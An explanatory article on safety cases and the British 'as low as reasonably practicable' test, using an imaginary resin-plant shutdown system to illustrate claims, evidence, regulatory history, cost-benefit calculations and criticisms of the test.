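# Safety cases for computer systems and the ALARP test

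## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system can be a nuclear reactor, an oil platform, a set of railway signals or a computer program. Usually the organisation that runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or another independent reviewer checks it for flaws. The practice developed in British industry, largely after serious accidents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes its spread from nuclear power to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and recently to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

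*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) points out that absolute safety is unattainable. A safety case is therefore an argument that a system is safe enough, measured against a stated definition of tolerable risk. No one can argue that something is safe wherever and however people use it, and Kelly gives a house brick as an example. The case must therefore specify which version of the system it covers, the system's boundaries, how long the system will run, and which threats, such as sabotage, it excludes.

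A chemical plant might make a resin in a large heated vessel. The reaction gives off heat, and the hotter the mixture gets, the faster it reacts. If the cooling fails, the temperature can climb until the vessel bursts. The plant therefore has a shutdown system. Sensors measure the temperature, and when the temperature passes 150 °C, a computer program closes the feed valves and floods the vessel with coolant. Emergency shutdown in a hazardous chemical plant is a standard example of such protective equipment, listed in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*.

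*Understanding risk assessment*, a guide from IOSH, the professional body for workplace safety, defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the likelihood of that harm combined with how serious it would be. In the resin plant, the hazard is the hot mixture, which is present even when nothing goes wrong. The risk depends on how often the cooling fails, how often the shutdown system then fails as well, and how many people are nearby. Installing the shutdown system lowers the risk but does not remove the hazard, whereas using a recipe that gave off no heat would remove it. The residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen precautions are in place.

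The duty holder is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, which here means the company that runs the plant. It may buy software and advice from other firms, but it is still responsible for the safety case. On nuclear sites, the licence holder cannot delegate its responsibility for safety, according to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

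### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors now use, gives as a sample claim that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate.

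Suppose the resin company hands an inspector 10,000 test results and a certificate for every sensor. The inspector cannot tell from these whether anyone tested a violent runaway reaction or only a slow rise in temperature, or how the results bear on the chance of a burst vessel. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, found that they commonly contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid often found a convincing argument in industrial cases, but only after annotating and cross-referencing the documents themselves. The regulator, ONR, warned inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022, since replaced) that it might not be appropriate to assess a case with this problem until its main claims were clear.

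The opposite fault is easier to spot. If the company writes that its software will always shut the reactor down in time but offers no supporting test, analysis or record, it has made only an assertion. Kelly calls evidence without argument "unexplained" and argument without evidence "unfounded". He adds that an organisation can have a document with "Safety Case" on the cover without having a safety case.

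Here is a short safety case for the shutdown system. The plant and its target of one failure in 1,000 demands are imaginary. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act.

- Claim 1: The shutdown system is acceptably safe for this reactor, running this process, on this site.
  - Claim 1.1: Closing the feed valves and adding coolant at 150 °C stops every kind of runaway reaction that the engineers have identified. Evidence: the hazard study, heat calculations, trials in a small vessel.
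  - Claim 1.2: The system fails to take that action no more than once in 1,000 demands.
    - Claim 1.2.1: Broken or worn hardware seldom defeats it, because two computers with separate sensors and valves work side by side and either can stop the reaction alone. Evidence: failure rates of the parts, and an analysis of anything that could disable both sets at once.
    - Claim 1.2.2: Mistakes in the specification or the program seldom defeat it. Evidence: reviews, analysis of the code, test results, operating records.
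  - Claim 1.3: Staff keep the system in the condition that the case assumes. Evidence: maintenance schedules, training records, a log of software changes.
  - Claim 1.4: The residual risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. Evidence: the further precautions that the company considered, with their costs and benefits.

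The arguments are the steps from one level to the next. If the chosen action works, the system takes it when needed, and staff keep the equipment in order, then the vessel can burst only if the system fails, which is rare, or if there is a runaway that nobody foresaw. Claim 1.4 is that reducing the remaining risk is not worth the cost. The two-computer design in claim 1.2.1 follows an example from Wilson and colleagues, who note that duplicate channels suffice only if they fail independently. The failure rates of the parts are therefore not enough to support the claim, since a shared power supply could disable both computers at once.

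A safety case has so many levels because nobody can test "acceptably safe" directly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe top claims of this kind as too vague for evidence to support or refute, so the safety case's writer splits them until evidence can settle each of the lowest claims.

Engineers often draw the tree as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are called "goals" and items of evidence are called "solutions". "Strategies" connect them and give the reasoning behind each split, while side boxes record context and assumptions. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the same structure with plainer names. It puts a claim at the top, an argument node beneath it, and sub-claims or evidence beneath that. ONR instructs its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation.

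### Two kinds of failure, and how a case copes with doubt

Claims 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 are separate because hardware and software fail in different ways. A random failure comes from physical deterioration, such as a valve sticking or a sensor burning out. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but engineers can measure the failure rate over many similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or code, and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia gives incorrect sensor data and a particular combination of inputs as typical triggers. Programs do not wear out, so software failures are systematic. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes the same division in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

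A programmer who wants the system to ignore broken sensors might write code that discards any reading more than 20 degrees above the last one. In a violent runaway, the true temperature rises by more than that between readings, so the program would discard the readings that should trigger a shutdown. The second computer runs the same code and would discard them too. Duplicating the hardware therefore strongly supports claim 1.2.1 but does not support claim 1.2.2.

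The two claims also call for different reasoning. *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) distinguishes deterministic arguments, which prove that something cannot happen, from probabilistic ones, which calculate how often it will. It adds qualitative arguments, which show that the developers followed a standard or a design rule. An author who mixes these has to convert one into another. For example, a proof that the program contains no design faults becomes a failure rate of zero in the sum for claim 1.2. There is no obvious way to convert a record of careful development into a failure rate, and Bishop and Bloomfield observed that most software standards of their day concentrated on the development process, which gives no reliability figure.

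Any step in an argument may also be wrong. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore propose building two chains of argument to the same claim that share no assumptions. They found this pattern in an existing case for a nuclear pressure vessel. One chain relied on the science of fracture, which indicated that the vessel would leak before it broke. Periodic inspection would find the cracks, and if it missed one, a leak detector would shut down the reactor. The other relied on the operating record of similar vessels.

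They also noticed that a plant with two protective systems of different design may need only one argument for each, while a plant with a single system needs several arguments for it. The resin plant's two computers run the same program, so it counts as having one system for claim 1.2.2.

### Goal-setting and prescriptive regulation

Whether a company needs such an argument depends on how the law is written. Under prescriptive regulation, the law specifies the precautions, and the company complies by taking them. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) cites the British Power Press Regulations 1965, under which nobody could use a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. Under goal-setting regulation, the law specifies the result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Wilkinson's example is the Factories Act 1961, which required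 firms to securely fence every dangerous part of their machinery, without specifying which parts were dangerous or what would count as a fence.

For the resin plant, a prescriptive rule might require two temperature sensors and a monthly valve test. A goal-setting rule would require the company to prevent runaway reactions so far as is reasonably practicable. The company would then have to provide a safety case, which is its explanation of why two sensors and a monthly test are enough.

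Wilkinson's main argument for this arrangement is that only the operator knows the installation in depth, and the regulator cannot be there all the time. Prescription can also work well. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power press rules, together with active inspection, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that anyone researched the causes in detail. But a legislator can foresee the dangerous moment with power presses because they are much alike, and cannot list in advance the faults in shutdown programs, which differ from plant to plant and may not have been written yet.

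In practice the two approaches mix. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the operator commits an offence by running the facility differently from how the case describes, so the operator has in effect written its own prescriptive rules. He also thinks the system needs a regulator competent enough to challenge the case and legally able to stop the operation.

### How the requirement spread

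The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. The conditions attached to the licence require a safety case, and the requirement is now in condition 23. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* explains that most of these conditions set goals and leave the specifics to the duty holder.

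Chemical plants were next. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and the newly formed Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety, set up an expert committee on major hazards. After a second disaster, at Seveso in Italy in 1976, a European directive adopted many of the British ideas. From 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, their installation and its management, and the major accidents that might happen there. The regulations now in force date from 2015.

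The offshore oil industry did not have to produce safety cases until after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry reported in November 1990 and endorsed safety cases for offshore installations. Barrell (1992), who then ran HSE's offshore division, writes in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that HSE consulted on draft regulations in February 1992. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations date from the same year.

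Wilkinson describes what some operators did when they had to prepare a safety case. One saw the regulations coming and moved its living quarters onto a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, with the length calculated from the predicted effects of a pipe failure on the main complex. Another discovered long runs of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. These examples are decent evidence that preparing a case can lead operators to change their hardware, though they are successes chosen by a supporter of the system and do not measure how many accidents it prevented.

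Railways followed with the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994. By 1997 the Ministry of Defence was asking for safety cases for ships and for defence systems in general, and its Defence Standard 00-55 required one specifically for software.

### From early design to decommissioning

According to Kelly, Defence Standard 00-55 called for three versions of the software safety case: a preliminary one after the developers have defined and reviewed the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. Other industries choose their own milestones. The operators of the Sizewell B nuclear power station presented safety cases before they first loaded fuel, before they first generated power, and before they exported any power to the national grid.

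The resin company's preliminary case would contain the tree above with almost no evidence in it. One failure in 1,000 would be a design target, and the company would list the tests and analyses it planned to run, then replace these plans with results as the work went on. Starting this early also lets the argument shape the design, which a case written afterwards or for show cannot do. If the heat calculations showed that acting at 150 °C would be too late to stop the reaction, the engineers could lower the limit while that still meant changing only one line of a specification.

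Work on the safety case continues after the plant opens. A new recipe that reacts faster would undermine claim 1.1, and a software update would mean checking claim 1.2.2 again, so someone has to trace each change through the tree. For nuclear sites, ONR also expects a full periodic review, normally at least every ten years, in which the licence holder compares the plant with current standards and checks for ageing equipment. The case has to cover decommissioning from the beginning, because some hazards, such as stored radioactive waste, are just as dangerous the day after operations end.

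ONR rewrote its guidance on safety cases in June 2026, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for simpler ones. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR says it aims to return them to practical documents that staff use to run a site safely. ONR is also revising its principles, and the final version should appear in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). In the draft, ONR cautions that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because people also have to carry out what the case requires. At the resin plant, those people include the technician who is supposed to test the valves every month.

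## What "as low as reasonably practicable" requires

Claim 1.4 in the resin plant's safety case is that the residual risk is as low as reasonably practicable. To support this claim, the company has to weigh each further precaution against its cost. The rules for doing so come largely from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a mass of rock fell from its side and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, and the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, had not supported it with timber or a lining. A fossilised tree inside the rock had left a slippery surface that did not bind to the material around it.

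The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The Board's only defence was to prove that this had not been reasonably practicable. It argued that the side had seemed strong and firm, and that having to line this road would mean lining every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1949 because only roads that needed support had to be supported, and the Board had not weighed the risk against the cost of removing it.

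Lord Justice Asquith described the owner placing the risk on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner may leave out a precaution only after showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must therefore still take a precaution when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

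The burden of proof lies with the owner, so the people suing the Board did not have to show that lining the road would have been worth the money. Asquith also expected the owner to weigh the risk against the expense before any accident. The evidence for claim 1.4 is a written record of that assessment.

In its guidelines for inspectors, HSE treats Edwards as the key case and notes that the courts have otherwise said little about what the phrase means. The guidelines set out HSE's own reading of the law. If a company disputes that reading, a court decides.

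### The 1974 Act

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a similar duty on employers in general. Section 2 requires them to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Section 3 requires them, with the same qualification, not to expose anyone else to risk through their business. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety, follows Edwards in interpreting those words in *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022).

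The term ALARP does not appear in the Act, and ORR avoids it for that reason. SFAIRP describes how far the duty holder must go, and ALARP describes the state of the risk once the duty holder has gone that far. HSE applies the same tests to both, although a prosecutor must use the wording of the law that the company allegedly broke. The major-accident regulations of 2015, which cover chemical sites, instead require "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit the consequences. HSE reads this as a duty to reduce the risk of a major accident, including the risk of damage to the environment, to ALARP.

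### What counts as risk and what counts as sacrifice

The resin company has to count the risk to its own staff, other workers and the neighbours. HSE expects it to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Whether that includes an unlikely event such as an earthquake depends on how bad the consequences would be. The company assesses the risk to hypothetical people, such as someone in good health who works exactly forty hours a week beside the vessel, or a child who is always at home in the nearest house. It also has to assess the site as a whole, because it could make almost any risk look small by dividing the risk into enough parts.

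The sacrifice includes the cost of buying, running and maintaining the precaution, and any production the plant loses because of it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* excludes costs that fall on anyone other than the company and the cost of a more expensive version than the job needs. If the company argues that lost production makes new valves too expensive, it has to show that they would still be too expensive if it fitted them during planned maintenance. An oil company generally cannot count the oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform as lost production, because it can sell that oil later. Any money the precaution saves is subtracted from its cost.

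Whether the company can afford the precaution is irrelevant. HSE explains that it has to give duty holders a level playing field, so it ignores their size, their finances and whether a project would still be viable. Otherwise two companies with identical vessels could owe their workers different levels of protection because one was short of money. That company would also gain a cost advantage over the competitor that had paid for the precaution.

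ORR tells its inspectors to compare the cost of a precaution for one piece of equipment with the risk from that piece, even if the company has many like it. The Coal Board's argument about every road in every mine would fail this test. HSE also points out that a precaution may be too expensive to install everywhere but reasonably practicable at the few locations where the risk is highest.

### How much risk is tolerable

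Weighing cost against risk sets no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous process would pass if every available precaution were expensive enough. HSE added a limit in its tolerability framework, which it first published in 1988 and set out again in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The framework divides risks into three regions, with the following guideline figures for one person's risk of death.

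| Region | Risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP and the duty holder reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the legal duty remains |

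Suppose the resin plant's cooling fails once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 demands. The vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years. A worker who spends a quarter of the year within lethal range has a 1 in 40,000 chance each year of being killed by a burst. That risk is in the tolerable region, so the company must show that it has reduced it to ALARP. Other hazards on the site would add to the worker's risk.

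The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A company therefore proves little by showing that it is under the limit, and most of the pressure to improve comes from the ALARP duty.

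HSE sets a separate limit for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies to a major industrial site as a whole, so the resin company would have to add together the risks from all its vessels. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

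Public concern can also lead a regulator to act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s the annual risk of dying from a domestic gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action because some of those incidents happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants in danger.

### The regulator's worked example

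Where the risk is tolerable and the right precaution is not obvious, a company can use cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both the reduction in risk and the cost of the precaution in money. HSE gives the example of a company deciding how much to spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has a lifetime of 25 years.

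Over 25 years the chance of an explosion is about 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000, so the benefit of eliminating that risk is one four-thousandth of the harm an explosion would do.

| Harm | Number | Value of preventing one | Total harm | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
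| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| Total | | | £37,134,000 | £9,283 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend up to £9,283. Under the ALARP test, it must multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here. With a factor of 10, it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

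The company subtracts the plant losses it expects to avoid from the cost of a precaution. If the explosion would also destroy £40 million of equipment, preventing it saves the company an expected £10,000 over the 25 years. A £100,000 precaution then has a net cost of £90,000, and the company can no longer rule it out.

The values in the table date from 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. With that figure, the deaths alone come to £11,320, more than the original total, and at a factor of 10 they would justify spending about £113,000. HSE now groups non-fatal injuries by length of absence from work, so updating the other rows takes more than substituting new values.

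In 2001, when its benchmark was about £1 million, HSE explained that the figure values a reduction in the risk of death and is not the value that society or a court might put on a real person's life. At the current figure, reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £23.

### Discounting and uncertain inputs

HSE describes the example as a method of coarse screening. It leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the further in the future they fall. The government's standard rate is 3.5% a year, but HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits because it expects the value people place on safety to rise by about 2% a year as they grow richer. Discounting at 1.5% would reduce the £9,283 to about £7,700. Future running costs shrink faster because they are discounted at the full 3.5%, so a precaution that looked too expensive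 before discounting can become one that the company must take.

The estimate of how often the explosion happens matters more. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Suppose a precaution costs £150,000, which is 16 times the benefit of £9,283. If the limit is 10 times the benefit, the company could apparently leave the precaution out. But if explosions are really three times as likely, the benefit is about £27,800, the ratio falls to 5.4, and the company has to install it. HSE therefore does not find the argument for leaving out a precaution compelling when the cost exceeds the limit by less than the uncertainty in the inputs, unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value. A program's failure rate is harder to estimate than a valve's, so the same calculation for software is much less certain.

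### Where the disproportion factor comes from

HSE has no formula for the factor. Its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear inspectors took this as their starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb.

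The choice of factor can decide whether a company must install a precaution. In the explosion example, a £50,000 precaution costs 5.4 times its benefit, so a company that used a factor of 3 could leave it out, while one that used 10 would have to install it.

HSE bases the rising scale on Lord Justice Tucker's remark in Edwards that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry, though it admits that no authoritative case settles whether the factor should rise with the risk. It also argues, on practical grounds, that errors in the estimate do more damage when the risk is high, and that a larger factor partly compensates for them. That is sensible, but a single number then has to cover both the legal bias towards safety and the analyst's possible mistakes.

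The regulators also differ on how to treat disasters. HSE wants the judgement of gross disproportion to take account of the possibility of many deaths at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. ORR tells railway inspectors that duty holders need not consider the social and political reaction to an accident with several deaths, which it regards as a matter for government and regulators.

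### Choosing between precautions

A company often has several options that pass the test. Suppose the plant in HSE's example could choose among these three, whose costs and effects are imaginary:

| Option | Risk removed | Cost | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra alarm | 60% | £10,000 | £5,570 | 1.8 |
| Second shutdown system | 90% | £70,000 | £8,355 | 8.4 |
| Different process | 100% | £250,000 | £9,283 | 26.9 |

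At a factor of 10, only the different process is expensive enough to reject, so the company has to install the second shutdown system, even though the alarm is the best value for money. HSE requires the option with the lowest residual risk whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and says the law rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option".

HSE measures each option against the present situation, which here is a plant with neither the alarm nor the second system. If the company already had the alarm, the second system would remove only another 30% of the original risk. That extra step would cost £60,000, about 21 times the benefit, so the company could leave it out. An unbuilt plant has no present situation, so HSE starts from an option it already knows to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and asks whether anything further is worth adding.

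Designers can avoid some of this arithmetic by following HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which recommends starting with the safest practicable design and moving to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. The resin company would begin with the recipe that gives off no heat. If its customers could not use the resin from that recipe, HSE might have to accept the heat-producing one, because HSE does not reject a design that is essential to the business. The company would still have to reduce the risks of the heat-producing recipe to ALARP.

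An old plant may lawfully be more dangerous than a new one. Fitting a precaution to existing equipment usually costs more than designing it in, and the installation work can be hazardous. An old plant also has fewer years left to benefit from the precaution. If the plant in the example had 5 years to run instead of 25, eliminating the explosion would be worth £1,857, and the company would have to spend at most about £19,000.

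### Good practice usually replaces the calculation

For everyday hazards, companies seldom need to do these sums. They can instead follow relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE accepts as meeting the law for a given hazard. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists Approved Codes of Practice and HSE guidance as the main written sources of good practice. Standards can also qualify, including those of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508.

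A company that follows one of the codes has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters that the code covers. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

Following good practice works as a shortcut because the people who established it have already considered the risk, the cost and what is technically feasible. HSE says that a duty holder who follows it need not repeat that work, though the legal duty remains. HSE probably makes most of its own judgements by comparing what a company does with relevant good practice.

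Good practice differs from common practice, and HSE warns that a method may be universal in an industry and still fall short of ALARP. Good practice also changes, for example when new technology makes a better control affordable. If sensors that cost £50,000 when the resin plant opened now cost £500, the company has to reconsider them.

A company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to avoid following good practice. HSE allows a different set of precautions only if the company demonstrates unequivocally that they are at least as effective. The company also cannot use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk, excuse poor engineering or override a specific legal duty, and HSE does not accept the analysis alone as an ALARP case. If good practice requires two temperature sensors, the resin company can therefore use the analysis to decide whether to add a third, but not to justify removing one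 to save money.

Following good practice is a less reliable shortcut for major hazards. HSE says that good practice covering all the risks is particularly likely to be missing where the law requires a safety case. The industries that must write safety cases are therefore the least able to rely on someone else's judgement of what is reasonably practicable. A standard may cover the resin plant's valves and sensors without covering how its particular reaction, program and operators interact.

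In such situations, HSE expects the company to review how accidents could happen, apply relevant good practice, and then look for other ways to reduce the risk. The company must adopt any that are reasonably practicable. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. For example, a second shutdown system of a different design would probably persuade an inspector more than a calculation that the first one almost never fails.

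### The status of the guidance

Most of HSE's detailed advice on ALARP dates from 2001 to 2003. By June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and had moved the old ones to the National Archives, along with *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2025). It was also preparing to republish the tolerability framework as web pages but did not intend to change the principles.

HSE appears not to have replaced the inspectors' guidelines by December 2026. In its current description of how it regulates, HSE says that it still relies on the framework, whose principles have not changed, and directs readers to the archived 2001 document. The archived guidelines remain a detailed account of how HSE has applied the test, but a company writing a safety case now should not assume that their figures are current. The duty in the 1974 Act and the decision in Edwards do not depend on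 the review. However, the government has accepted in principle a taskforce's proposal to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* and Minhinick (2026), in *Building Our Nuclear Nation*.

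## Disputes over how the ALARP test should be read

HSE assumes in its calculations that a company must keep spending well past the point where cost equals benefit, and that somebody can estimate the benefit. Economists think this extra spending conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and at least one safety specialist thinks the estimates are guesswork. In 2025 a review for the British government complained that nuclear operators and regulators apply the test so strictly that they waste money on risk reductions too small to matter.

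### Gross disproportion and cost-benefit analysis

Conventional cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution only if it costs no more than it is worth. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve the apparent conflict between this rule and the gross disproportion test that some regulators apply. In HSE's chemical plant example, the limit on spending was £9,283 under the conventional rule and about £93,000 under the gross disproportion test.

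The economist's objection is that the extra money could do more good elsewhere. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 for preventing a death, a disproportion factor of 10 can oblige a company to spend £22.6 million for each death it expects to prevent. If a hospital could save a life for £2,264,000, £22.6 million would save ten lives there.

But the hospital would probably not receive the money. A company that leaves out a precaution normally keeps the savings, while its workers and neighbours bear the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, whereas the court in Edwards put the burden on the mine owner who exposed others to the danger. That is a reason for some margin in favour of safety, but it does not show why the factor should be 10 instead of 2. The argument is weaker when the public pays for the precaution through taxes or electricity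 bills.

HSE defends the margin on practical grounds, saying it compensates for imprecise estimates. How large a margin this justifies depends on how imprecise the estimate is. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be three times the company's estimate or one third of it. The average is about 1.7 times the estimate, so even an economist who accepted no bias towards safety would multiply the benefit by 1.7. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the multiplier would be about 5. It reaches 10 only when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 20.

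Part of the conflict therefore disappears once the economist allows for uncertainty. Uncertainty justifies a small factor for a valve with a long service record, and a large one for equipment whose failure rate nobody knows to within a factor of 20. But a company that has already used the most pessimistic failure rate has allowed for the uncertainty, so any further factor needs another reason, such as fairness to the people at risk.

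### Whether to predict probabilities at all

Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, would abandon most of this arithmetic. He distinguishes statistics, which come from large and representative samples, from prediction. Road accidents are common enough to provide statistics, but explosions at a particular type of chemical plant are too rare, so analysts use data from other events. For instance, most recorded leaks from process equipment are small, and Miller argues that they have different causes from the large leaks that lead to disasters. The analysts then multiply probabilities as though the failures were independent.

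He cites a controlled study from 2002 in which consultants' predictions of risk varied by a factor of 10,000. If the company's estimate is in the middle of such a range, it could be 100 times too low. The averaging above would then give a factor of about 50, so the usual 10 would be too small.

Miller also objects that averages conceal the circumstances that cause accidents. In 1999 a train passed a signal at danger at Ladbroke Grove in London, and the crash killed 31 people and injured more than 250. The railway had rejected a system called Automatic Train Protection, which should have prevented the accident, partly because an analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. The signal was on a curve, where it was hard to tell which track it controlled. A low bridge hid it until trains were very close, and electrification of another track partly obscured it. Miller thinks nobody could have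 reliably quantified these features.

Lord Cullen's inquiry nevertheless found the analysis sound. Miller replies that a ratio of 3.1 is meaningless when the error could be so much larger. His more damaging point may be that 3.1 might not amount to gross disproportion. HSE's early rules of thumb ranged from 2 to 10. With a factor of 10, the railway would have had to install the system even if the analysts' figures were right, so the accident is as much a warning about the choice of factor as about prediction.

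Miller proposes replacing the calculation with a "Well-Reasoned Argument", in which the company identifies the foreseeable hazards at every stage of the plant's life and works out their consequences. The company removes or reduces each hazard where it can, then shows that its remaining safeguards work in the relevant scenarios and do not share a cause of failure. It also follows good practice and guards against design errors. It applies every other control unless the cost is greatly disproportionate to the risk, judged by logic or by what society expects.

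The amount of detail needed depends on the design. If the pipes can withstand any pressure the process could produce, the company does not need to trace every way that pressure might rise. If it buys cheaper pipes, it has to analyse those scenarios, including operators' mistakes and faults in the control software.

This approach would suit the resin plant in one respect. The shutdown program that discards sudden jumps in temperature may stop every slow runaway and miss every violent one. Its average failure rate describes neither situation, and an engineer who tried to calculate that average might stop before finding the fault. Miller similarly reports that in his own studies of explosions, physical models of a few chosen scenarios gave him better insight and cheaper solutions than probabilistic models, at about the same cost. His report reflects one analyst's experience with a hazard whose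 physics engineers can simulate.

Miller's legal argument is weaker. He points out that British law imposes no general duty to quantify risk, and that the offshore regulations dropped their requirement to do so in 2005. He also interprets a set of guides on statistics for judges and expert witnesses as making complex risk models inadmissible. But these guides do not bind courts, and he notes that nobody has tested such models in court after a major accident.

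Hazards with no accident record are the hardest test for his proposal. His criticism of statistics is strongest there, because no statistics exist, but his alternative relies on deciding which scenarios are foreseeable, and that decision also involves probability. He argues that a company could treat an explosion as unforeseeable if it required an unusually large and well-protected pipe to rupture, an unlikely wind and a random failure of the shutdown system, all at the same time. An engineer who accepts this is implicitly multiplying three small probabilities. Long experience with pipes and wind supports that judgement, but two competent reviewers of a new kind of system could disagree about what is foreseeable and have no record to settle it.

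The same difficulty arises with cost. Miller says that truly unreasonable precautions are obvious, such as building a nuclear power station deep underground. Most decisions are less clear. The second shutdown system costs £70,000, and its benefit is worth £8,355 at HSE's frequency of one explosion in 100,000 years, but £835,500 at one in 1,000 years. Someone who refuses to estimate the frequency must either require the system regardless or decide by instinct. Miller gives good reasons to examine scenarios first and to distrust a calculation that only narrowly justifies omitting a precaution, but he does not show how to judge whether a cost is disproportionate without at least a rough range for the likelihood of an accident.

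### Whether the test drives endless spending

The government's review calls for more cost-benefit analysis, whereas Miller wants less. In 2025 the Prime Minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which published 47 recommendations that November. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) reports that ALARP sometimes forces risk ever lower even when the benefit is negligible. He says operators and regulators concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

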